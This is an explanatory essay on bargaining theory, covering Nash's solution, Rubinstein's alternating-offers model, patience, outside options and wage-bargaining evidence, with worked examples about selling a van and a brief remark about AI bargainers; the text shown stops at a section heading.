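# Patience, alternatives and commitment: what decides the split in bargaining, and which advantages an AI would hold over a person

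## The bargaining problem and Nash's solution

Bargaining theory is the part of economics and game theory that studies how two parties divide the gain from a deal they both want, such as a wage agreement, house sale, company merger or trade treaty. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties share an interest in reaching an agreement but have conflicting interests over its terms.

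A van owner will sell for no less than 5,000, and a buyer will pay up to 6,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather deal than not. At a price of 5,400, the seller is 400 better off than if she had kept the van, and the buyer is 600 better off than if he had not bought it. Their gains add up to 1,000 at any price between 5,000 and 6,000, so the price affects only how they divide this total gain from the deal, which is called the surplus.

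Each party's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the two never agree. Here the seller keeps a van worth 5,000 to her and the buyer keeps his money. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Any price in the range is efficient if agreed promptly, since a different price would only move money from one party to the other. The outcome is inefficient if the sale falls through, or if the two lose time and sleep haggling for weeks. Muthoo therefore separates the question of whether the parties to a bargain waste some of the surplus from the question of how they divide the rest.

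### Why the surplus does not fix the price

Suppose the seller holds out for 5,950 and the buyer for 5,050. Both would rather give way than lose the sale, but each would much prefer that the other give way. Their reservation prices don't determine which of them will.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Edgeworth illustrated this difficulty with Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. Crusoe offers wages and Friday offers labour. Starting from a contract picked at random, they can usually find a change that both would welcome, and they keep making such changes until any further change would help one man at the other's expense. Edgeworth showed that these final contracts form a line, which he named the contract curve. At one end of the usable stretch Friday gains nothing over working by himself, and at the other end Crusoe gains nothing. In between, the two men want to move in opposite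 directions, and the choice of contract is "arbitrary in the absence of arbitration". For the van, the contract curve is the range of prices from 5,000 to 6,000.

Edgeworth's general conclusion was that "Contract without competition is indeterminate". Competition would narrow the range of possible prices. If a second buyer were willing to pay 5,900 for the van, the first could no longer hope to get it for 5,050. Where there was no competition, Edgeworth proposed that an arbitrator should choose the contract with the greatest total utility. This rule can't settle the price of the van if a unit of money matters equally to both parties, because the total gain is then 1,000 at every price in the range.

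He also expected indeterminate contracts to breed concealment, and quoted his fellow economist William Stanley Jevons, who held that the buyer's art lay in discovering the seller's lowest price while hiding his own highest one. But the split can be indeterminate even when both limits are known. Suppose they are, and each party writes down a share of the 1,000 without seeing what the other writes. If the two demands fit within 1,000, each party gets what it wrote; if they don't, there is no sale. If the seller writes 700 and the buyer writes 300, either of them would have lost the sale by asking for more and received less by asking for less. Each demand is therefore the best reply to the other, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The same is true of 500 and 500, 900 and 100, or any other pair of demands that adds up to 1,000. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics*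 that this most natural way of modelling a bargain has a continuum of equilibria, and that economists who want an even split from it have to add some reason why that split should stand out.

For a long time, economists tended to attribute the split to a vague "bargaining ability", as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, thought it depended on psychological traits that their theory did not model.

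### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash broke with that tradition in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two highly rational people who know each other's preferences fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". He left out their haggling and listed conditions that the outcome should meet, which economists now call his axioms. He then showed that only one possible outcome meets them all.

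Nash measured each person's gain from a deal in utility, a number for how much that person wants an outcome. An observer can infer these numbers from the person's choices among gambles. If no deal has zero utility and the buyer is indifferent between getting outcome A for certain and tossing a coin between outcome B and no deal, then A has half the utility of B. The unit is arbitrary, so doubling all of the buyer's numbers would represent the same preferences.

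In plain words, the four axioms are these:

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on one deal when another available deal would make both of them better off.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same.
- Scale invariance: the outcome does not depend on the units in which anyone measures either party's utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a certain deal from a wide range of deals, they would still choose it after some of the other deals became unavailable.

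Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

where u1 and u2 are the two parties' utilities from the deal, and d1 and d2 are their utilities at the disagreement point. When money measures utility, the product for the van at price p is (p − 5,000)(6,000 − p). At a price of 5,200 this comes to 200 × 800, or 160,000. At 5,700 it is 210,000. It peaks at 5,500, where each party gains 500 and the product is 250,000.

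The van case is simple enough to solve without the product. The possible gains lie on a straight line from 1,000 for the seller and nothing for the buyer to the reverse. Efficiency requires an outcome on that line, and symmetry requires its midpoint. Rasmusen notes that these two axioms suffice whenever people with the same utility function split a fixed sum. The other two axioms extend the result to asymmetric cases, such as when one party dislikes risk and so values each extra unit of money less than the one before.

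Maximizing the product of the gains is the only rule that satisfies all of Nash's axioms, and the proof is short. Scale invariance lets us choose units so that each party gains exactly 1 from the deal with the largest product. No other possible deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one. Their expected gains would have a product above 1, so the original deal would not have had the largest product. We can therefore add imaginary deals to form a bigger, symmetric set in which gains still never add up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry together select the deal that gives 1 to each party. That deal is also in the real set, so by independence it remains the solution when the imaginary deals are removed.

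Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who each own a few objects. Nash assigned each of them a utility for every object. In his solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Jack also gave up his hat, the gains would be 14 and 3, and the product would drop to 42. The gains of 12 and 5 don't mean that Bill got more than twice as good a deal as Jack, because their utility scales have no common unit. Doubling all of Jack's utilities would double every product, so the same swap would still have the largest one.

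Not every theorist accepts the independence axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms. These also lead to a unique solution, in which each party's gain is proportional to the most it could have gained. In the van example, both rules give a price of 5,500. Now suppose a regulation caps the price at 5,700. Nash's price stays at 5,500, since the cap removes only deals that the parties would not have chosen. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the seller's best possible gain falls from 1,000 to 700 while the buyer's remains 1,000, so they divide the surplus in the ratio 7 to 10 and the price falls to about 5,412. There is a case for a lower price even though the cap still allows 5,500, because the seller has lost her most ambitious demands and perhaps some room to bargain.

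A more practical objection to assuming efficiency is that real bargainers often fail to achieve it. Freyberger and Larsen (2023) analysed alternating offers between buyers and sellers on eBay. They estimated that for the median product, 35% of negotiations end in impasse even when the buyer values the good more than the seller does. This doesn't contradict Nash's theorem, which assumes that the bargainers know everything about each other, because people haggling on eBay don't know each other's limits. But it does limit the theorem's use, since Nash's solution only describes how bargainers divide a surplus if they manage not to lose it.

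It is also somewhat unclear whether 5,500 is a forecast or a recommendation. Nash wanted to work out what each person should expect to get, but he also wrote of "fair bargains". Binmore and colleagues take the figure as a forecast, and think the theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be. The forecast is the relevant reading for anyone who wants to know which party will get the larger share.

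### Unequal bargaining power

The even split is closer to an assumption than to a discovery about how people bargain. Nash explained that the symmetry axiom expresses equality of bargaining skill. If two people have equal skill and face the same possibilities, there is no reason for either to get more.

Economists who want to allow for unequal splits therefore drop symmetry and keep the other axioms. The parties then choose the deal that maximises a weighted product,

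(u1 − d1)^α × (u2 − d2)^(1 − α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. It stands for the first party's bargaining power, and 1 − α stands for the second party's. With α at one half, the rule selects the same deal as Nash's original one. For the van, write x for the seller's gain, so that the buyer's gain is 1,000 − x. The weighted product is largest where α/x = (1 − α)/(1,000 − x), and solving for x gives 1,000α. The seller's bargaining power, in other words, is just her share of the surplus. An α of 0.7 gives her 700 and a price of 5,700. An α of 0.2 gives her 200 and a price of 5,200.

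This is convenient for an economist who needs a split to plug into a larger model, but as an explanation of the split it is circular. Suppose the van sells for 5,800, so the seller gets 800 of the 1,000. The explanation is that she had bargaining power of 0.8, but we know that only because she got 800. Had the van sold for 5,100, an α of 0.1 would have fitted just as well, and no price between 5,000 and 6,000 could count against the formula. Economists who use it often admit this. Escrihuela, Ferrarese and Iozzi write in a 2022 working paper that the bargaining-power term "captures some undefined ability of the parties" to affect the outcome.

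The formula becomes testable if α is assumed to stay the same from one deal to the next. If the same two people later bargain over a trailer with a surplus of 400, an α of 0.8 from the van implies that the seller will gain 320, which could turn out to be wrong. Even if she did gain 320, that would show only that her advantage is stable. Predicting whether she would keep it against a different buyer, or if she needed the cash by the weekend, requires knowing what α depends on.

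Nash (1950) later derived a solution in two ways in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, once from axioms and once from a model of the negotiation itself. Such a model specifies who can make which moves and when, and the split follows from what rational parties would do under those rules. If one party comes out ahead, the theorist can trace the advantage to some feature of that party's situation. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) connected the two approaches in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. They showed that when the parties take turns making offers, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from the risk that talks break down.

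There are four competing explanations for why bargainers split gains unequally, or why they don't. The larger share may go to the more patient party, who loses less by rejecting an offer and waiting for a better one. It may go to the party with better alternatives, who loses less if the talks fail. It may go to whoever can credibly refuse to concede more, so that the other side must take what remains or get nothing. Or shared ideas of fairness may keep the split near equal, whatever advantages either party holds. To judge whether an AI system would out-bargain a person, we have to consider each explanation separately, because the AI could easily be more patient than the person but have no better alternatives.

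## First answer: the more patient party gets more

The economist John Cross remarked in 1969 that if it did not matter when two parties agreed, it would not matter whether they agreed at all. Binmore and colleagues, who quote him in their 1989 survey, take this as a sign that the split may depend on how much each party minds delay. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Rubinstein proved that the two parties' patience determines the split in a model where the passing of time is the only pressure to settle.

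### Taking turns

The rules resemble haggling at a market stall. The seller names a price. If the buyer accepts, the sale goes through. If he refuses, time passes and he names his own price, which she can accept or refuse, and so on. There is no deadline, and earlier offers bind no one. Each party knows everything about the other, including their level of impatience. If they never agree, neither gains anything.

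Delay hurts because each party would rather have a gain sooner than later. The discount factor, written δ, measures how much: it is the value today of one unit received a round later. Let a round last a week, and let the seller of the van have δ1 = 0.95 and the buyer δ2 = 0.90. A gain of 100 next week is worth 95 to her now and only 90 to him, so she is the more patient. (Few people lose 5% a week by waiting. The figures are large so that the effects are easy to see.)

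Write x for the share of the surplus that the seller gets when she makes the offer, and y for the share that the buyer gets when he makes it. The seller wants to leave the buyer as little as he will accept. If he refuses, he can make an offer a week later and get y, which is worth δ2y to him today. She therefore offers him exactly that:

1 − x = δ2y

When it is the buyer's turn, he reasons about her in the same way. By refusing she could get x a week later, so he offers her what that is worth today:

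1 − y = δ1x

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ2(1 − δ1x), and solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

For the van this is 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.690. The seller asks 5,690 and gains 690, which leaves the buyer 310. He accepts because the 345 he could get next week is worth only 310 to him now. If the buyer makes the first offer, he keeps 345 and she gets 655. She gets roughly two-thirds of the surplus either way, and going first is worth about 34 to whoever does it.

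If both parties had a discount factor of 0.90, a seller who went first would get 526. Raising only hers to 0.95 would bring her another 164. More generally, a party in Rubinstein's game never does worse by being more patient.

### Why no other split survives

If the parties took every threat at face value, any split could be an equilibrium here, just as when they wrote down their demands. Suppose the buyer announces that he will refuse any offer that leaves him less than 500. If the seller believes him, she can do no better than to give him 500. But if she offered him 460, he would do better to accept, because sticking to his plan would get him at most 500 next week, which is worth 450 to him today. Game theorists rule out such empty threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that are each party's best reply at every point of the game.

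Only one split passes this test. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce, and we can follow it using the van's numbers. At first we know only that the seller will get between 0 and 1,000 when she proposes. The buyer can't get more than 1,000 when his turn comes, and 1,000 next week is worth 900 to him now. He will accept anything above 900, so she can be sure of at least 100. But that means he can't get the full 1,000 on his turn, because she would turn down any offer below 95, the present value of that 100. The most he can expect is 905, which is worth 814.50 to him today, so her guaranteed minimum rises to 185.50.

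The same reasoning lowers her maximum. When the buyer proposes, she can expect at most 1,000 the following week, which is worth 950 to her now, so he can keep at least 50. That 50 is worth 45 to him a week earlier, when she proposes, so she can get at most 955. The next pass lowers her maximum to about 916.50. Each pass multiplies the gap between her minimum and maximum by δ1δ2, which is 0.855 here. After fifty passes the gap is less than one unit, and both approach about 690.

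The parties also agree at once. Delay destroys some of the deal's value, so a proposer can always offer the other party what waiting would be worth to it and keep the value that delay would have destroyed. The more patient party gets the larger share because it would lose less by waiting. Immediate agreement is hard to reconcile with real negotiations, many of which drag on or fail, as those on eBay do. Economists have mostly tried to explain such delays by what the parties don't know about each other. Binmore and colleagues thought a full explanation was still missing.

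The result does not require people to discount the future at a constant rate. Many people are present-biased, meaning that they mind a delay more if it starts now than if it starts later. *Time Preferences and Bargaining* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2018) proved that under present bias there is still only one equilibrium, and it is efficient. But *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch, 2012) found that multiple equilibria and delay can return if one party minds a round's wait less when it starts now than when it starts in the near future.

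### When offers come quickly

The advantage of going first depends on how long a round lasts. Someone who has just refused a price has no reason to wait a week before naming another. If the seller and the buyer each reply within a day, she gets 675 when she goes first and 670 when she doesn't. As the time between offers shrinks towards nothing, both figures approach the same share of the surplus,

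r2 / (r1 + r2)

where r is a party's discount rate, the speed at which a gain loses value with time. (For a round of length one, δ = e^(−r).) The seller's rate is about 5.1% a week and the buyer's about 10.5%, which gives her 0.67 of the surplus, or about 673.

At this split, a short delay costs both parties the same amount. The seller loses 5.1% a week on 673 and the buyer loses 10.5% a week on 327, or about 34.5 a week each. If the seller held out for more, she would lose more from a delay than the buyer would, so he could refuse.

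The split depends only on the ratio of the two discount rates. If, more realistically, the seller discounts at 5% a year and the buyer at 10%, the seller still gets two-thirds of the surplus, even though a day's delay would cost each of them only about 0.09. It is hard to believe that so small a loss would decide which of them gets an extra 333.

The mathematics is also less secure when the parties lose so little by waiting. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. A party that insists on 60 cents can then credibly turn down 59, because 60 cents next round is worth more to it than 59 cents now. They judge that this seldom matters, since people usually measure money more finely than their own impatience. That seems reasonable for offers a month apart,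 but less convincing for offers a few minutes apart, where the formula r2/(r1 + r2) is supposed to apply.

### When each round costs a set sum

Some costs of haggling do not depend on how much a party stands to gain. A lawyer who bills by the hour charges the same whether the client is about to gain 1,000 or 10. Rubinstein also solved this version of the game, and found that the party with the lower cost per round gets everything or nearly everything. Suppose each round costs the seller 5 and the buyer 6. If the seller makes the first offer, she gets the entire 1,000. If the buyer makes it, she gets 995 and he keeps 5, the amount another round would cost her.

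The two indifference conditions show why no moderate split is stable. With x and y now measured in money, the seller offers the buyer what he would get by refusing, so 1,000 − x = y − 6. The buyer does the same for her, so 1,000 − y = x − 5. The first equation implies x + y = 1,006 and the second implies x + y = 1,005, so no split satisfies both.

*The Bargaining Trap* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) explains where the extra unit goes. Whoever makes an offer can take as much from the other party as that party would lose by refusing. Every two rounds, the seller takes 6 from the buyer and he takes 5 from her, which leaves her 1 ahead. In a game without a deadline, this advantage builds up until he has nothing left to give.

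When a buyer discounts future gains, delay takes a fixed proportion of what he stands to get, so he can be pushed down by less and less as his share shrinks. With a discount factor of 0.90 a week, he loses 5 by waiting a week for a gain of 50, but only 1 by waiting for a gain of 10. A buyer who instead pays a fixed 6 for each round of bargaining loses the same amount by refusing, however small his gain.

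In Rubinstein's version, the squeeze stops at 1,000 only because the rules allow no price above 6,000. Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that without that rule the buyer would pay more than the van is worth to him, because he can stop paying 6 a round only by reaching an agreement. The price is again capped at 6,000 if a party that has just heard an offer may also walk away. If the two costs are equal, there are many equilibria, and in some the parties settle only after a delay.

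A forecast that depends so heavily on whether a round costs 5 or 6 is unreliable. Combining the two kinds of cost gives more sensible numbers. Suppose the buyer discounts at 0.90 a week as before, but also puts a value of 50 on ending the haggling. By Schweighofer-Kodritsch's formula, the seller captures 69% of this 50, the same share as of the surplus itself, which raises the price by about 34 to 5,724. A small dislike of haggling would push the price past 6,000 only if the seller had almost unlimited patience.

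### How patience becomes bargaining power

Rubinstein's game gives a value for α, the bargaining power in the weighted version of Nash's solution. When offers come quickly, the parties reach the deal that maximises the weighted product with α = r2/(r1 + r2). An economist could estimate the two rates from, say, the interest each party pays on a loan, and so predict the price before the sale.

In the other game that Binmore and colleagues linked to Nash's solution in 1986, the parties don't mind waiting but fear that the talks will collapse. Each refusal ends the talks with probability p, perhaps because the van's engine fails. The algebra is almost the same, with 1 − p in place of the discount factor. The party that goes first gets 1/(2 − p) of the surplus, which is about 513 of 1,000 when p is 0.05 and falls towards 500 as p approaches zero.

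Each game leads to its own Nash solution. As Binmore and colleagues stress, the utilities must reflect the parties' reason to settle. If that reason is impatience, the utilities describe how each party feels about delay, and the disagreement point is what each would get if the talks never ended. If it is fear that the talks will collapse, the utilities describe attitudes to risk, and the disagreement point is what each would have after the collapse.

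Real negotiators often face both pressures. The 1989 survey shows that when offers come quickly, each party's weight in the Nash product is then 1/(λ + r), where λ is the rate at which talks break down. Suppose neither party would gain anything after a breakdown. Without any risk of one, the seller of the van gets 673. She gets 576 if λ is 0.1, which is about one chance in ten of a breakdown each week, and 523 if λ is 0.5, or about four chances in ten. Both parties face the same risk, so it reduces the more patient one's advantage. Patience brings a much larger share only if delay is the main harm from failing to agree.

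### Being taken for patient

So far, each party has known exactly how impatient the other is. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied the case where one party doesn't know this about the other. The outcome then depends on what that party believes about the other's impatience at the start.

Binmore and colleagues work through a version with fixed costs. Suppose a round costs the seller 5, which both parties know. It costs the buyer either 15 or 2, and only he knows which. If she knew that his cost was 15, she would take the entire surplus. If she knew that it was 2, she would get only 2 herself. She makes the first offer, and what she asks for depends on how likely she thinks it is that his cost is 15:

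- If she puts the probability above 50%, she demands all 1,000. A buyer with a cost of 15 gives in. A buyer with a cost of 2 refuses, and a round later he offers her 985, which she accepts.
- If she puts it between 35% and 50%, she asks for 15. The high-cost buyer accepts, while the low-cost buyer refuses and gets the whole surplus a round later.
- If she puts it below 35%, she asks for 2, and either buyer accepts.

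So a buyer with a cost of 15 can end up with nothing, 985 or 998, depending only on what she believes about him.

In the first case, the seller learns from the refusal that she was wrong about the buyer. A high-cost buyer would gain nothing by spending 15 on another round to save 15 on the price, so a buyer who does this must have the lower cost. Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied a variant in which the buyer can choose how long to wait before he replies. If the seller initially thinks he probably has the higher cost, a low-cost buyer waits about 67 rounds, long enough that the wait would have cost a high-cost buyer the full 1,000. He then offers 5,000 for the van, and she accepts. The wait has cost him 133 and her 333, so a patient party may have to waste part of the surplus to prove that it is patient.

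These results depend on an added assumption about what the seller concludes when the buyer does something unexpected. Without it, a wide range of demands can be equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any such assumption for general use. The exact thresholds of 35% and 50% are therefore less reliable than the general idea that seeming patient helps a bargainer. Real differences in patience have some effect in the laboratory, but *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) found that the effect averaged less than 3.5% of the sum at stake.

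### Who may make offers, and when

The split in Rubinstein's game depends heavily on both parties having an equal right to make offers. Suppose only the seller may name prices, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. If he refuses, he must wait a week for her next price. A gain next week is worth only 90% as much to him today, so she never has to offer him more than 90% of the most he could gain in any week. That maximum therefore can't exceed 90% of itself, so it must be zero. She gets the whole surplus even if he is much more patient than she is, so patience helps a party in this game only if it can make counter-offers.

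A deadline can also outweigh patience. Suppose the talks must end after two offers, and the buyer makes the second. He could then demand the entire surplus, which is worth 900 to him today. The seller therefore has to offer him 900 at the start and keeps only 100, although she is more patient. If there are three offers and she makes the last one, she gets 955. These figures also appeared in the proof that the equilibrium is unique. The further off the deadline is, the closer her share comes to 690, whoever makes the last offer.

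The speed of each party's replies also matters. Suppose the buyer needs two weeks to make a counter-offer, while the seller still needs only one. Refusing an offer now means a two-week wait for him, so 0.81 replaces 0.90 in the formula, and the seller's share when she goes first rises from 690 to 824. The buyer is no more impatient than before, but in this game a slow reply has the same effect as impatience.

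In Rubinstein's game, predicting who will get more requires knowing who is more patient and also who can make offers, how fast, and until when. Later models, in which a party may have a reputation for stubbornness, depend much less on these details of procedure.

### What the parties do while they disagree

While the van remains unsold, the seller and the buyer can do little to each other except refuse offers. A union and an employer, or two firms discussing a merger, keep dealing with each other during the talks, and their conduct affects how much each loses from disagreement. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds this conduct to Rubinstein's game. After every refusal, the two parties choose how to act towards each other, and their choices determine what each receives until the next offer.

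In one of their examples, an agreement would give the parties 1 per round to divide between them. Until they agree, each can cooperate or act selfishly. They get 0.4 each if both cooperate and nothing if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that party gets 0.6 and the other loses 0.2. In one equilibrium, both parties would act selfishly after any refusal, so disagreement is worth nothing to either, and they agree at once on Rubinstein's split. If both are very patient, this is close to half each.

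But there are other equilibria. Suppose that whenever the second party refuses an offer, the first cooperates while the second acts selfishly. The second then makes up the first party's loss of 0.2 in its next offer. Refusing therefore brings the second party a net 0.4 for that round instead of nothing, so the first has to offer it more. The first party keeps to the arrangement because it gets its loss back, and the second does because cheating would return them to the even split, which is worse for it. When both are very patient, the first party's share falls from about 0.5 to about 0.3. The reverse arrangement would hold the second party to 0.3.

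Busch and Wen proved that if both parties are patient enough, any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than these minimum shares can be an equilibrium. Even though both parties are fully rational and have no secrets from each other, in some of these equilibria they agree only after a long delay. In another, they never agree and collect 0.4 each forever, so together they lose a fifth of what an agreement would have brought them.

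Rubinstein's model predicts a single split because accepting an offer ends the game, so no one can punish a party for accepting. A party will therefore take any offer that is at least as good as refusing. If the parties must also choose how to act while they disagree, each can reward or punish the other's behaviour in the next round, and these rewards and punishments can sustain many different arrangements.

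The split is unique again if the payoffs during disagreement are fixed in advance. It is also unique in Busch and Wen's second example, where a party that acts selfishly towards a cooperative one gains 0.9 and the cooperative one loses 1.1. Compensating the victim would then take more than the arrangement is worth.

Their objection therefore matters little for a one-off sale like that of the van. It matters more in wage talks, where a union that has refused an offer can still choose whether to strike or keep working under the old contract. When both sides in such talks are patient, many different splits are possible, and knowing which side is more patient may no longer tell us which will get more.

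## Second answer: the party with better alternatives gets more

So far, the seller of the van has had only one possible buyer. Suppose a dealer will also pay her 5,300 for it whenever she asks. The dealer's offer is her outside option, which is what a party gets by walking away for good and taking its best alternative. Selling to the dealer would leave her 300 better off than keeping the van, and the buyer would get nothing. Economists disagree about how much the dealer's offer would raise the price she gets from the buyer. Most people would expect it to raise the price, but on one account it makes no difference.

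This comparison assumes that both parties discount the future equally, so neither has an advantage in patience. Without the dealer, each would get about 500 of the 1,000 surplus.

### Splitting the difference

On the common view, the dealer's offer raises the seller's disagreement point from nothing to 300. That leaves 700 for her and the buyer to divide, and Nash's solution gives each of them half. She gains 650 in total, he gains 350, and the price is 5,650. If the dealer's offer is worth 600 to her, only 400 is left to divide, so she gains 800 and he gains 200. Each additional 100 from the dealer raises the price the buyer pays by 50.

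Economists call this splitting the difference. Many apply it to wages, following a model of unemployment by Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides. In that model, the disagreement point is that the worker goes back to looking for jobs and the employer waits for another applicant. Anything that makes unemployment more bearable should therefore raise wages, even for people who never lose their jobs.

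### When a threat to leave counts

But the seller can get 500 from the buyer without mentioning the dealer. Leaving for 300 would make her 200 worse off, so the buyer has no reason to believe she would do it. According to the outside option principle, an outside option affects the split only if it is worth more to its holder than they would otherwise get from bargaining. The other party then has to match it, but doesn't have to exceed it. An offer worth 300 leaves the split at 500 each, and an offer worth 600 gives the seller exactly 600.

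The principle grew out of Shaked and Sutton's *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), which studies a firm that can switch, with some friction, from one worker to another. Adamuz Peña's *Essays on Bargaining with Outside Options* sets out a simpler version in which the alternative is a fixed sum. It follows the rules of Rubinstein's game, except that a party can also leave just after refusing an offer.

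Let both parties have a discount factor of 0.99 a week. As before, x is the seller's gain when she makes the offer and y is the buyer's when he makes it. The first equation keeps its form, because the buyer has no alternative:

1,000 − x = 0.99y

When the buyer makes the offer, the seller can refuse it and then either wait a week or go to the dealer. He has to match whichever is better for her:

1,000 − y = the larger of 0.99x and the dealer's offer

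Without the dealer, x is about 502.5, and waiting for it is worth 497.5 to her. If the dealer offers 300, that is less than she gets by waiting, so it drops out of the second equation and doesn't change the split. If the dealer offers 600, that is more, so the buyer has to match it and keeps 400. When she proposes the split, she leaves him 396 and gets 604, and the extra 4 is the usual advantage of proposing.

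She can't use the dealer's 600 to get 800. If she asks for 800, the buyer can refuse, wait a week and offer her 601. She could then leave with 600, or refuse and get 604 a week later, which would be worth only 598 to her at that point. She does best to accept the 601, so the buyer has no reason to give her 800.

The two rules lead to quite different gains for the seller:

| Value of the dealer's offer | Splitting the difference | Outside option principle |
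|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 300 | 650 | 500 |
| 600 | 800 | 600 |
| 900 | 950 | 900 |

The rules also give different splits when both parties have alternatives. Suppose the seller's alternative is worth 300 and the buyer has found another van that would leave him 450 better off. Splitting the difference gives her 425 and him 575. Under the outside option principle they still get 500 each, because neither would gain by leaving.

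A good alternative also does not add to the advantage of patience. With the earlier discount factors of 0.95 for the seller and 0.90 for the buyer, the seller would already get at least 655. An offer of 600 from the dealer would therefore not help her, although it would have helped a less patient seller.

### Accidents, and income during the talks

Splitting the difference gives the right answer if the talks might end against the parties' will. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) notes that the outside option principle fails when the parties' only reason to settle is fear of a breakdown. Suppose each refusal carries a 1% chance that the talks collapse and the seller has to go to the dealer for her 300. The dealer's price then affects the value of every refusal, and working through the two equations again gives her about 650.

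It is also right about money that a party receives while the bargaining is still going on, which is called an inside option. Suppose there is no dealer, but a neighbour pays the seller 3 a week to use the van for as long as it remains unsold. If she refuses the buyer's offer, she now gets 3 straight away as well as the chance to make her own offer a week later:

1,000 − x = 0.99y

1,000 − y = 3 + 0.99x

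In the solution, she gets 652 when she makes the offer and 648 when the buyer does. If the neighbour kept paying forever, the payments would be worth 300 to her today, the same as the dealer's offer that had no effect.

The income matters because she receives it whenever she refuses an offer, and she can credibly refuse every week. But she can get the dealer's 300 only by giving up the 500 she expects from the buyer. A cost to the buyer has the same effect as an income for the seller. If there were no neighbour, but the buyer had to spend 3 a week on hiring a van until he bought one, she would again get about 650.

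### Wages and unemployment

The distinction matters a great deal in the theory of wages. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, argue that once an employer has found a suitable applicant, neither can credibly threaten to leave, because both would lose by starting their search again. They can only threaten to delay agreement. Hall and Milgrom's example is the wage talks between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, where the union builds a strike fund and the company builds inventories so that each can hold out longer. The workers never seriously consider resigning for good, nor does the company seriously consider replacing them all. Hall and Milgrom therefore predict that a law making it costlier to dismiss workers during a stoppage would not affect the wage.

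In their model, an employer and a job-seeker take turns making offers. For each day of disagreement, the job-seeker receives the value of not working, set at 0.71 of a day's output. The employer loses about a quarter of a day's output whenever it prepares a counter-offer. Each day there is also a 0.55% chance that the job disappears, so unemployment still has some influence on the wage. In a typical case, the job-seeker would accept total pay over the life of the job worth as little as 616 days' output, the employer would pay as much as 636, and they settle at 627.

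Now suppose that output per worker falls throughout the economy. Other jobs pay less, so being unemployed is worse. If workers and employers split the difference, wages fall by 93% of the drop in output. Employers make almost as much from each new worker as before, so they keep hiring. In Hall and Milgrom's model, wages fall by only 69% of the drop. Employers bear the rest and recruit less, and unemployment reacts about four times as strongly.

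This is closer to how unemployment behaves, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because Hall and Milgrom chose the daily chance of losing the job so that their model would match the observed swings. Their result is still useful because a rival version of the standard model could match those swings only by assuming that people's willingness to work is far more sensitive to pay than studies of labour supply suggest.

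Austrian data provide a more direct test. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) studied four reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others, depending on their previous pay. They calculated that an extra dollar of benefits should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents if wages split the difference. The actual rise was less than 1 cent, and their preferred analysis ruled out a rise above 3 cents.

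That is strong evidence against treating unemployment as the disagreement point for people who have jobs. But Hall and Milgrom's model may not be the right replacement. In their model, a job-seeker collects benefits while bargaining, which makes the benefits an inside option. Higher benefits should therefore raise the wages of people hired out of unemployment, but Jäger and colleagues found hardly any effect on those wages either. They also point out that other theories fit their results, including some in which a worker's relevant alternative is a rival job offer.

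### Alternatives that are themselves bargains

Unlike the dealer, who names a fixed price, a second private buyer would want to haggle, which changes what the alternative is worth. Suppose this buyer would also pay up to 6,000. If the seller could have both buyers bid openly against each other, they would push the price to 6,000 and she would take the entire surplus. If she can only stop haggling with one and start again with the other, the second buyer brings her nothing extra. Her threat to switch is not credible, because she would expect to get the same 500 from the second buyer a little later.

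Hall and Milgrom prove this for a worker who has found two employers, and the wage remains the same however often the worker may switch between them. They doubt that workers can often hold an auction instead, because an employer usually can't check what a rival has offered and the worker has a reason to exaggerate. Their doubt is an impression, since they found no empirical research on how employers and applicants negotiate. If they are right, a worker can gain from a rival offer only if the worker can prove that it exists or make the employers compete at the same time.

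Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, consider a seller who can choose between two buyers. Suppose the first buyer's limit is 1,000 above the seller's and the second's is 600 above it. The principle implies that a very patient seller will sell to the first buyer and gain 600. Abreu and Manea confirm this for strategies that ignore the history of the talks. If strategies can depend on that history, she could gain anything from 500 to 1,000, and she might sell only after a costly delay or to the second buyer.

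### Outside options in the laboratory

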